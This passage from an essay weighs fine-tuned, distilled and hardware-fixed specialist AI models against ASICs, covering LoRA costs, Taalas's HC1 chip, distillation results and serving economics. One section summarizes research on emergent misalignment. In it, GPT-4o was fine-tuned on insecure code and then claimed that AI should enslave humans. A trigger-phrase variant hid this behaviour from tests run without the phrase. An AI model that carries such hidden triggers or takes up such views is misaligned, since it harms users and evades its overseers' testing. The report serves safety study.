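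*B* starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training then adjusts only *A* and *B*. Afterward, the owner can permanently add *BA* to *W* or keep the adapter as a small separate file, which lets one server switch between many adapters for the same base model.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, calculates how much computation is saved by training an adapter instead of the full model. For each token, full fine-tuning takes about three multiplications per weight: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to calculate how that weight should change. With an adapter, the third step takes almost no computation, so the total is slightly more than two-thirds of that for full fine-tuning. The memory savings are much larger. Full fine-tuning has to store extra numbers for every weight, often at high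 precision, and usually needs about ten times as many AI chips as running the same model. Training an adapter needs only a few more chips than running the model.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the price. Training an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ multiplications for one pass through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. An Nvidia H100 working at 40 percent of its top speed would finish in about 13 minutes. Renting one costs a few dollars an hour, so the run costs about a dollar, and trying twenty settings would cost tens of dollars. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion weights would need about 28 GPU-hours, spread over many GPUs because no single one could hold it. At these prices, the main expense is usually the people who write and check the examples.

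Retraining means making a new base model from the beginning. Meta reported using 1.46 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, more than six million times the GPU time of the adapter run above. At the same rental rate, that would cost several million dollars for what is now a very small model.

The cost of revising a model depends largely on how much the developer wants to change, whereas even a tiny change to a custom chip (ASIC) usually means paying for new masks.

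### When an adapter is good enough

This matters little if adapters produce poor specialists. Thinking Machines Lab compared them with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using one dataset for instruction following and another for reasoning. It tested adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for each rank, because a badly chosen learning rate can make either method look worse than it is. High-rank adapters improved at almost exactly the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

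Some details help explain why other people had got worse results. Adapters worked best with a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so a developer who reused the settings from full fine-tuning would have got poor results. LoRA's inventors had also recommended attaching it only to the attention matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, but most of a model's weights are in other layers. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than one with 240 million weights in those other layers. Adapters' results also worsened more than those of full fine-tuning when each adjustment was based on a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help.

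The lab attributes the point at which an adapter falls behind to its limited capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits of information per weight, and memorizing typical training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million weights, so it could hold roughly 90 million tokens. This estimate is crude, because storing a text is different from learning from it. But few companies have that many tokens of worked examples for one task, and labs train base models on far more.

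Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They taught models programming and mathematics, either from about 100,000 questions with answers or from about 20 billion tokens of text. The larger collection is over 200 times the capacity estimated above. In the usual low-rank settings, their adapters learned substantially less than full fine-tuning did. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that adapters fall short on collections this large but disagrees about smaller ones, where the outcome seems to depend a good deal on the rank and on how carefully the developer chooses the settings.

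Adapters do best in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a problem many times and gets a reward for correct answers. In the kind the lab tested, each attempt yields about one bit of information, roughly whether the answer was right. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, and rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning in the experiments. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, and the lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its training too.

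Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning, so outside checks are useful. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated parts of the work on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with 6,400 examples in the supervised runs. It also found that adapters can match full fine-tuning when there is little data. Outside reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab measured how well the models predicted the next token in the examples, which isn't quite the same as how well they would handle an insurance claim in a working product.

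### What fine-tuning damages and what it can't supply

When developers adjust a model's weights for a new task, they change the same weights that the model uses for everything else. The new examples don't reward it for staying good at its old tasks, so those skills can decay. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, though it is often only partial. Developers can reduce it by mixing in some general examples, making fewer adjustments, or using adapters. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues, models with adapters kept more of their ability outside programming and mathematics than fully fine-tuned models did. An adapter's low rank limits both what it can learn and how much it weakens the model's other skills. Removing a separate adapter also restores the base model exactly, because the original weights are still there.

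A shortage of data is harder to get around. Given only a few dozen examples, a model may memorize them and miss the pattern they illustrate. Developers can get more examples by having a stronger model write them, which is a form of distillation. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written answers, but it needs a reliable way to grade attempts, and the model has to succeed sometimes. If every attempt fails, all of them earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore can't use this method to produce a specialist in a task the base model can't do at all.

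Adapters also go out of date. The numbers in *A* and *B* are corrections to one particular *W*, and a new base model has different weights, often in matrices of a different size. To move to the new model, the owner has to train the adapter again and test the result. The owner can reuse the training examples, so this may take a day of work, whereas the owner of an outdated ASIC has to start a new design. Sometimes the new base model does the job better than the old specialist without any fine-tuning. A developer of specialists can therefore lose its advantage to the next base model, as chip designers in the 1990s could lose theirs to the next CPU.

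### The breadth that remains

A model fine-tuned on insurance claims can still translate a poem, though perhaps a little worse than before. The designers of an ASIC, by contrast, leave out everything its task doesn't need. A fine-tuned model has as many weights as its base model, and each token takes as much computation to produce. Fine-tuning, the cheapest way to make a specialist model, therefore improves performance on the task or allows a shorter prompt, but it doesn't provide the efficiency that makes people buy specialized chips.

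Retraining a model for one task can also change its behavior on others in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that all contained a security hole and never mentioned it. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 percent.

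Insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. When the researchers kept the same code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model behaved normally on the other questions. The model may have learned something about what sort of assistant secretly harms its users, and applied it everywhere. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a developer who tested it without the phrase would have missed them.

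A small change to a model can produce emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training on examples of bad medical advice, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough. The repair can be small too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behavior.

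A Bitcoin-mining ASIC can't fail this way because it has no other behavior to corrupt. The difference matters for Drexler's hope that narrow AI services would be safer than one general system. Those services would be limited in what they can do, whereas a fine-tuned specialist is a general model whose most recent training was narrow. A hundred specialists, each fine-tuned differently, are still a hundred general models. A developer who wants a model with only narrow abilities has to train a small one from the start or remove abilities from a large one by some method other than fine-tuning.

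### A chip that contains one model

Taalas instead fixed the weights in hardware. Its first chip, the HC1, appeared in February 2026 and runs only Llama 3.1 8B. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes this as encoding a finished model's weights in the transistors themselves. According to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), the weights are stored in mask ROM, so the masks determine their values during manufacturing.

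Models are fixed in silicon to avoid moving data. To produce each token, a model like Llama 3.1 8B uses all of its weights, and an ordinary AI chip has to fetch them from separate memory. At 16 bits per weight, that is 16 gigabytes for every token. Nvidia's H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model at most 300 times a second for a single user. Nvidia's own figure for the H200 is about 230 tokens a second. On the HC1, the weights are already next to the circuits that use them.

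Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* lists the same model at 1,936 tokens a second on Cerebras's chips, 916 on SambaNova's and 609 on Groq's. All three companies specialize in fast inference. In tests of Taalas's public chatbot, heise got almost 16,000 tokens a second, and the hardware site CNX Software got 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions. When CNX's reviewer asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot produced only a 14-chapter outline, in 0.064 seconds.

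The speed is real, but the savings are less certain. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, says the system costs a twentieth as much to build as the alternatives and uses a tenth of the power. Futurum cites about 200 watts for the chip, and Taalas lists a 2.5-kilowatt server. These are the company's own numbers, and heise noted when the chip came out that there were no independent measurements. Single-user speeds also overstate the HC1's advantage, because a GPU can fetch the weights once and use them for many people's requests at the same time, so its total output is far more than 230 tokens a second. The difference in cost per token must be much smaller than the difference in speed.

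The model on the chip is also worse than the original. To make it fit, Taalas compressed the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. A 3-bit number can take only eight values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality, and The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the compression, says it "clearly impacts model quality". Taalas planned to use standard 4-bit numbers in its second generation, the HC2.

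Size also limits models fixed in silicon. The HC1 measures 815 square millimeters, close to the largest chip that a factory can make in one piece, and has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 chips. The HC2 is supposed to be considerably denser. Taalas planned to use it for a leading-edge model in the winter of 2026, but that model will still need many chips.

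Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, supposed that putting a new model into hardware must take a long time, since the chip used an unusual number format. Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared. Bajic says that the process takes only two months. Both can be right, because Taalas spent its first two and a half years developing the general design, which later models can reuse. If its ROM resembles the kind that IOActive describes, a new model would change only a few layers of the chip, and the masks for the others could stay the same. That would make the HC1 much cheaper to revise than an ordinary ASIC, but each new model would still require new chips, and the old ones would go on running the old model.

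Taalas builds AI models directly into silicon, so it needs customers who will accept an older model. TBPN's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that the economics work if people will use a model that is at least three months old, and that demand for old models such as GPT-3.5 lasted a long time. That may be true for sorting emails or running a voice menu. Programmers are harder to persuade because they tend to switch as soon as a better model comes out.

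The user of an HC1 can still set the length of the context window, and the chip accepts LoRA adapters. With an adapter, the chip has to compute *Wx* from the fixed weights and *BAx* from numbers in rewritable memory, then add the two. A rank-16 adapter would take up about 88 megabytes at 16 bits per number, against 3 gigabytes or more for the built-in weights. The adapter serves much the same purpose as the patch that a careful designer allows for in startup code. The owner can therefore use the two cheapest ways of specializing a model, prompts and adapters, but not full fine-tuning or retraining. If Thinking Machines Lab is right about how much adapters can do, that is a smaller loss than it sounds, at least until a better base model comes out.

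The HC1 is the most specialized AI chip on the market, yet it runs a general-purpose chatbot. Like a mining ASIC, it computes a single mathematical function, but that function can continue any text, so it is also odd to call the chip narrow.

On August 6, AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs, announced an agreement to acquire Taalas (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on November 17, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, including up to $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, which can load a new model as soon as it is trained.

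## Distilling a specialist from a generalist

A fine-tuned specialist takes as much computation to run as its base model, but distillation can produce a much smaller one. The developer trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The student can have a different structure, and on a narrow task it sometimes does as well as the teacher. Chips have no real equivalent, because running a task on a CPU doesn't help produce an ASIC for it.

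### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard form. Suppose the teacher is a network that labels photographs. It computes a score for every possible label and turns the scores into probabilities. If label *i* has the score *v*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*v*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*v*ⱼ/*T*)

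*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a photo of a dog gets a score of 4 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "teapot". At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 4, they soften to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order is the same, but the wrong answers have more influence on the student's training. This helps because an ordinary label only identifies the photo as a dog, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show that it looks more like a wolf than a teapot. A well-trained network often gives wrong answers probabilities of one in a million or less, which would have almost no effect on training at temperature 1.

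The student computes its own scores *z*ᵢ for the same photo, and the same formula converts them into probabilities *q*ᵢ at the same temperature. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

*L* = −*αT*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ − (1 − *α*) ln *r*

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the second term, *r* is the probability the student gives the true label at temperature 1. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on the first. Developers who have no true labels can drop the second term.

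The factor *T*² compensates for high temperatures, which flatten the probabilities and so weaken the training signal. In the dog example at temperature 4, a student that gives each label a probability of one third gets 1.10 for −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, and a perfect match only lowers that to 1.02. This sum pushes the student's score for label *i* with a strength of (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/*T*. With *n* labels, a high temperature and scores that average zero, the push is roughly (*z*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)/(*nT*²), so multiplying by *T*² keeps it about the same size at any temperature. At high temperatures, the student is therefore learning to copy the teacher's scores.

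Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20. The large network had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, which made it less sensitive to position. The small network gained much of this benefit without training on shifted images.

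### Learning from written answers

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so the same loss works for it. But people who rent a model usually get only its text, or at most the probabilities of a few tokens. They can still have the teacher write answers and fine-tune the student on them. This loses the information in the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. However, a long answer contains thousands of tokens, and if the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn each step.

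DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a model with 671 billion weights, to reason through problems at length. It then used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. A student model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. That student saves more memory than arithmetic, because R1 has to keep all its weights in memory but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token.

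DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model reached 47.0 percent in the same competition and did worse than the distilled model on all the other tests too. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with smaller models had produced no meaningful improvement. Learning from a teacher is easier because the student model doesn't have to find the solutions itself.

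The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, did better than GPT-4o on some tests and worse on others. It solved 28.9 percent of the competition problems, about three times as many as GPT-4o, and had a higher rating on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site (954 to 759). But it scored lower on graduate-level science questions (33.8 percent to 49.9) and on another programming test (16.9 percent to 32.9). Whether it is superior to the best closed models, as DeepSeek claims, therefore depends on the test.

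### When a teacher is worth having

A developer could also train the small model directly on ordinary text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a large set of experiments at Apple, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They trained each student only to match its teacher's probabilities, and found that a temperature of 1 worked best, unlike in the digit experiment.

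They measured each model's loss on new text, meaning how badly it predicts the next token. Their formula for the student's loss has this form:

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *G* × (*A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*)^*c*

*L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N* the number of weights in the student and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. *A*, *B*, *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the experiments. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a student with no limit on either would be as good as its teacher. *G* measures how hard the teacher is to imitate. It grows as the teacher improves, and it also depends on how well the student would have done without a teacher.

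A better teacher therefore has two opposite effects, since it lowers *L*ₜ and raises *G*. The student benefits at first, but beyond a certain point the teacher's predictions are so far from anything the student can reproduce that a stronger teacher makes a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. The teacher affects the outcome only through its loss, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text can do the same job as a large one, and is cheaper to run.

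Distillation beat direct training only when two conditions held. First, the student's training budget had to stay below a threshold, which was higher for larger students. With enough text or computation, direct training always caught up. Second, the teacher had to exist already or have further uses. Rough arithmetic shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the student has 1 billion weights and the teacher has 7 billion. For each token, training the student takes 3 billion multiplications (three per weight), and getting the teacher's answer takes 7 billion (one per weight). Training the teacher first on the same amount of text adds 21 billion per token. With that total of 31 billion, the developer could have trained the student directly on about ten times as much text.

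These experiments trained small generalists on English web text, whereas a specialist usually starts from a small model that is already trained, so the exact thresholds may not carry over. But developers of specialists tend to have few examples and a teacher model they can rent, and distillation did best under those conditions.

### Replacing calls to a large model

Many AI agents call a large model over and over for small, repetitive jobs, such as sorting a request or extracting a date from an email. Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that small models should do most of this work. By small they mean a model that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion weights. The group, from Nvidia, proposes six steps for the switch:

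1. Record every call that the agent makes to the large model, except those that involve talking to a person. Keep the prompts, the responses and any use of outside tools.
2. Gather 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential details.
3. Group similar calls automatically to find the tasks that keep recurring.
4. Choose one or more candidate small models for each task, considering their abilities, license and memory needs.
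5. Fine-tune each candidate on the examples for its task, often with an adapter, or distill the large model into it.
6. Retrain the small models from time to time on new records, along with the router, the program that decides which model gets each call.

Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could take over about 40, 60 and 70 percent of the calls in three open-source agents. These are guesses based on what the agents do, and nobody tested them by replacing any calls. The group disputes the usual objection that a larger model of the same generation will win even at narrow tasks because it understands language better. They reply that the research behind this objection leaves out fine-tuning, and that agents already break their work into pieces too simple to need much understanding.

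In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, Wang (2026) carried out most of this procedure at a company that makes scheduling software for home-care agencies. When a shift needs filling, an agent decides separately for each of up to 1,000 caregivers whether to offer them the shift. The company had been using GPT-5.4-nano, a fairly cheap OpenAI model. Wang trained adapters for two small Qwen models on 11,621 of its recorded decisions. A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made each decision.

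| | GPT-5.4-nano (teacher) | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by the scheduler's judgment | 86.6% | 70.5% | 88.8% |
| Unusable responses | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Unsuitable caregivers approved | 19.9% | not reported | 27.3% |
| Suitable caregivers rejected | 9.8% | not reported | 2.4% |
| Median time per decision | 7.1 seconds | 14.9 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

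A thousand decisions cost $1.90 to $7.70 with the teacher and an estimated $0.19 to $0.38 with the student, assuming the student's GPU is never idle. A smaller student with 4 billion weights was slightly faster, but 12 percent of its responses were unusable.

The cost and speed figures are more convincing than the gain in accuracy. The teacher and student disagreed in 77 cases, and the scheduler sided with the student in 48 and the teacher in 29, so the whole difference comes from 19 cases and one person's judgment. The student also approved unsuitable people more often than the teacher did, which is probably the worse kind of mistake. Wang had replayed old prompts, and the student was not yet handling real shifts.

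Wang also reports that the student matched the recorded decisions 91.3 percent of the time, while the teacher matched its own earlier decisions only 72.7 percent of the time when rerun on the same prompts. If random variation alone caused the teacher's disagreements with itself, even a perfect student could match a single run at most about 84 percent of the time. The recorded decisions must therefore differ from the new runs in some other way, perhaps because Wang had deleted rejections that lacked a clear reason. That deletion may also have made the student too ready to approve people.

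Wang's student is a cheaper specialist, but it is still a general language model. Distillation can produce much narrower models. Dey and Kumar (2026), in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, started with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from almost any table of data, and distilled it into networks that each handle one table. For census data, the student had 8,546 weights to the teacher's 53.2 million and predicted whether someone had a high income with 84.5 percent accuracy, against the teacher's 85.0 percent. Across six datasets, matching the teacher's probabilities worked better than training the same small network on the true labels alone. Each student is much closer to an ASIC than Wang's is, because it accepts only the columns of its own table and has no other abilities that retraining could corrupt.

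### The nearest thing in hardware

An engineer designing a spreadsheet chip would start from the spreadsheet program, which already defines exactly what to compute. The numbers a CPU had produced by running that program for a year would be nearly useless to the engineer. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 18 billion billion different pairs, so no list of sums could cover even addition, and a circuit that adds correctly 99 percent of the time is worthless for a spreadsheet. A distilled model, however, can be useful even if it gets one decision in nine wrong.

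There is at least one exception. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes an AI method that worked out a processor's entire circuit in under five hours, using only examples of its inputs and outputs. The method represented the processor as one very large logical function and refined it until the errors were gone. The manufactured chip runs Linux, so a working circuit can be learned from behavior, but the chip is another general-purpose processor and still had to be made in a factory.

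The ordinary route from general to specialized hardware is high-level synthesis, which uses software to compile a program into a circuit. Otherwise, engineers describe the circuit themselves, specifying how data moves at each clock tick. AI agents can do either. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 11 design tasks. Agents that wrote a program, compiled it and then improved the resulting circuit produced designs that were, on average, 2.6 times as fast as those from agents that described the circuit directly. The tests used FPGAs, which avoid the expense of manufacturing each design.

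Other agents go from a written request to a finished layout, the file from which a factory makes its masks. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, March 2026) reports that the team's agent designed a processor in 12 hours from a 219-word document, and compares the processor's speed to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* notes that nobody had manufactured the processor and that its layout was for an academic model of a factory process. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a later version of the agent read a paper about TurboQuant, a way of compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory, and designed a more specialized chip that uses it to run language models. The title of the team's report, listed in *CHIA* (2026), gives the time as 80 hours.

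*ChipOmni* (2026), from November, probably reports the year's most complete result without human intervention after the start. Its agent turned a written specification into the layout of a small single-chip computer, with a processor, memory, a timer and connections for other devices. The layout met its timing targets and passed the standard checks that come before manufacturing. It contains 224,181 standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of a few transistors each. That suggests a few million transistors at most outside the memory, compared with 53 billion on Taalas's chip. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) gives the best example of a circuit already in use. AI helped people design this hardware for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

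Agents don't yet do this reliably. In *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026), six agents made 396 attempts at 33 chip designs. Only 25.0 percent of the digital designs and 35.2 percent of the analog ones met the requirements. The agents had trouble when a change at one stage affected another, and they sometimes lost a working design while trying to improve it.

Better design agents may make ASICs cheaper to design, but using them would still differ from distilling a model in two ways. The design skill comes from a general AI model, not from the general-purpose chip that the ASIC replaces. A factory also still has to make the chip from the finished layout, whereas a distilled model is ready to use as soon as training ends.

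### What limits a student

A student model inherits only some of its teacher's errors. If a teacher's answers vary at random, a student trained on thousands of them tends to learn the most common answer for each kind of case, and can end up more accurate than the teacher. But the student learns mistakes that the teacher makes consistently. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a teacher's bias will pass to the student even if the examples are unbiased. A student can also add new errors. Dey and Kumar found that distillation sometimes widened the differences in error rates between racial groups, although overall accuracy barely changed.

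Inputs unlike the training examples are another danger, but a teacher's probabilities offer some protection. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student at first missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because it had learned that threes never occur. After the researchers raised its baseline score for "3", it missed only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. But when the training images included only sevens and eights, the student still misclassified 13.2 percent of the test images after a similar correction.

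Written answers offer much less of this protection, because they don't show the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. Long inputs can also be a problem. Wang tested the scheduling student on only 880 of 1,604 held-out cases, because the other prompts were too long for the student's setup. A company using the student would need another model for those cases unless it changed the setup. Policy changes also take longer with a student. While still using the large model, Wang's company found that the agent was approving only 2 of 49 caregivers. Changing one line of the prompt raised that to 40 in minutes. With a distilled student, the company would have had to collect new decisions and train again.

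The owner of a teacher may also forbid distillation. OpenAI's terms of use bar customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and other leading AI companies have similar rules. A model that schedules caregivers probably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but one that writes software might. Such rules are hard to enforce, since a request made for distillation can look like any other. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Companies can also withhold the model's full reasoning, which is what a student would learn most from. Since its first reasoning model in 2024, OpenAI has generally shown users only a summary. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation. A developer who wants a cheap specialist without such restrictions therefore depends on the quality of openly licensed generalists.

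## What it costs to copy and run a model

Once training ends, a model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing. Running each copy still costs money, which people often overlook when they conclude that AI has zero marginal cost, meaning that each additional copy is free. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can send in about two minutes. To run the copy, somebody has to load those 140 gigabytes into an AI chip's memory and pay for the chip and its electricity. At rental prices of a few dollars an hour, keeping one copy loaded for a year costs tens of thousands of dollars.

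Like a model, a chip's layout is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and using either one requires a physical chip. Manufacturing fixes the layout in the chip, but a chip that runs one model can later run another.

### Knowledge that outlives the machine

In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls digital neural networks immortal because their knowledge survives even if the hardware is destroyed, as long as someone has stored the weights.

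Mortal computation gives up the ability to copy a model from one machine to another. A digital circuit switches each transistor fully on or off, so small differences between transistors don't affect the answer, and every chip of the same design runs the same weights in the same way. An analog computer could exploit the electrical quirks of its own parts, perhaps using far less energy, but the weights it learned would then work only on that machine. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. A new machine can learn only by mimicking an older one's outputs, a form of distillation that Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation, and connects its advantages to problems such as climate change.

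By this definition even Taalas's HC1, with its weights fixed in silicon, is immortal, because the factory can make another chip that behaves identically.

People specialize partly because each person has to learn everything from the beginning, and few have time to train as both a surgeon and a lawyer. A developer of digital AI pays for broad training once, and every copy of the model has it. With mortal machines, whose learning can't be copied, the developer would have to pay to train each one, so it would often make sense to teach a machine only what its job required.

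Digital copies can also learn together. Thousands of them can each train on different data and then average what they have learned, which the Bristol abstract describes as millions of times more efficient than the way people share information. Labs do something like this when they train a large model on many chips, combining the copies' changes at nearly every step. Averaging is less dependable when copies have trained separately for a long time, because the same weight may serve a different function in each. Averaging a legal model with a medical model, for example, may not produce one that is expert in both fields.

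### What each token costs

For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per active weight, meaning a weight it uses for that token. In a dense model every weight is active, so a dense model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion operations per token.

The chip also has to read the weights from memory, a step that Taalas's chip avoids. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 racks can read the 140-gigabyte model at most 57 times a second, and the arithmetic for a single user's 57 tokens uses well under 1 percent of the GPU's computing capacity. Providers avoid this waste by batching requests from many users, so that each reading serves all of them.

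Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out how much batching helps with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi has 1 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for any one token, so it does less arithmetic per token than the dense model above but needs far more memory. At four bits per weight, the file is 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 GPUs takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read it.

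Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, and *B* people use the rack at once. Serving all of them takes about

max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

Here 1.5*B* is the time for arithmetic, and 869 + 0.5*B* is the time for moving data. The rack can do both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. The 869 milliseconds are spent reading the weights 1,000 times, and each reading serves all the users. The 0.5*B* comes mainly from each user's cache, a stored record of the conversation so far, which can't be used for anyone else.

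The rack takes 919 milliseconds with 100 users and 1,304 with 869. Each person waits about 40 percent longer, but the rack produces six times as many tokens per second. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding users only slows everyone down.

Real racks are slower than this. After fitting its calculations to 111 test runs, Epoch AI cut its estimate by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second. This estimate assumes speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The draft model is an unusual specialist, since its only task is to predict what one other model will write. Speculative decoding raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

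Batching helps less in long conversations. Kimi's cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so it would take about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, a length that coding agents can reach. At that length, the caches of about 110 users hold as much data as the model itself. Longer conversations also require more arithmetic, and at 25,000 tokens, adding users beyond about 130 brings no further benefit.

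### How much a small model saves

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a paper by Nvidia researchers, proposes moving agents' routine work to small models. It estimates that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and arithmetic as serving one with 7 billion. Nvidia sells the chips that run both, so it isn't obvious which result would benefit the company.

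Size alone explains most of that range, because the large models have 10 to 25 times as many weights as the small ones. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, so it does less than five times as much arithmetic as a dense 7-billion-weight model. But it needs 500 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller model needs 14 at two bytes per weight.

The costs in Wang's caregiver-scheduling experiment imply 5- to 40-fold savings, but the comparison is between an estimated hardware cost and OpenAI's price, which includes any profit margin.

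A newer chip can save as much as a smaller model. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. Serving more agents at once raises a system's total output but slows each agent down, so the count depends on how slow a service customers will accept. The first results cover one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on different chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, an older chip. Per megawatt, the figures are 61,400 and 2,600, a 24-fold difference on the same model. At the GB300's rate, each agent needs about 16 watts of chip power.

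Nvidia attributes the gain to the fast links that join 72 chips in a rack. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Nvidia configured the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis configured the older H200 and warns that better settings could improve its results.

### The cost of an idle specialist

An idle chip costs nearly as much to own as a busy one. If a model costs *c* per token when its chip runs at full capacity, and the chip produces only a fraction *u* of the tokens it could, each token costs roughly *c*/*u*.

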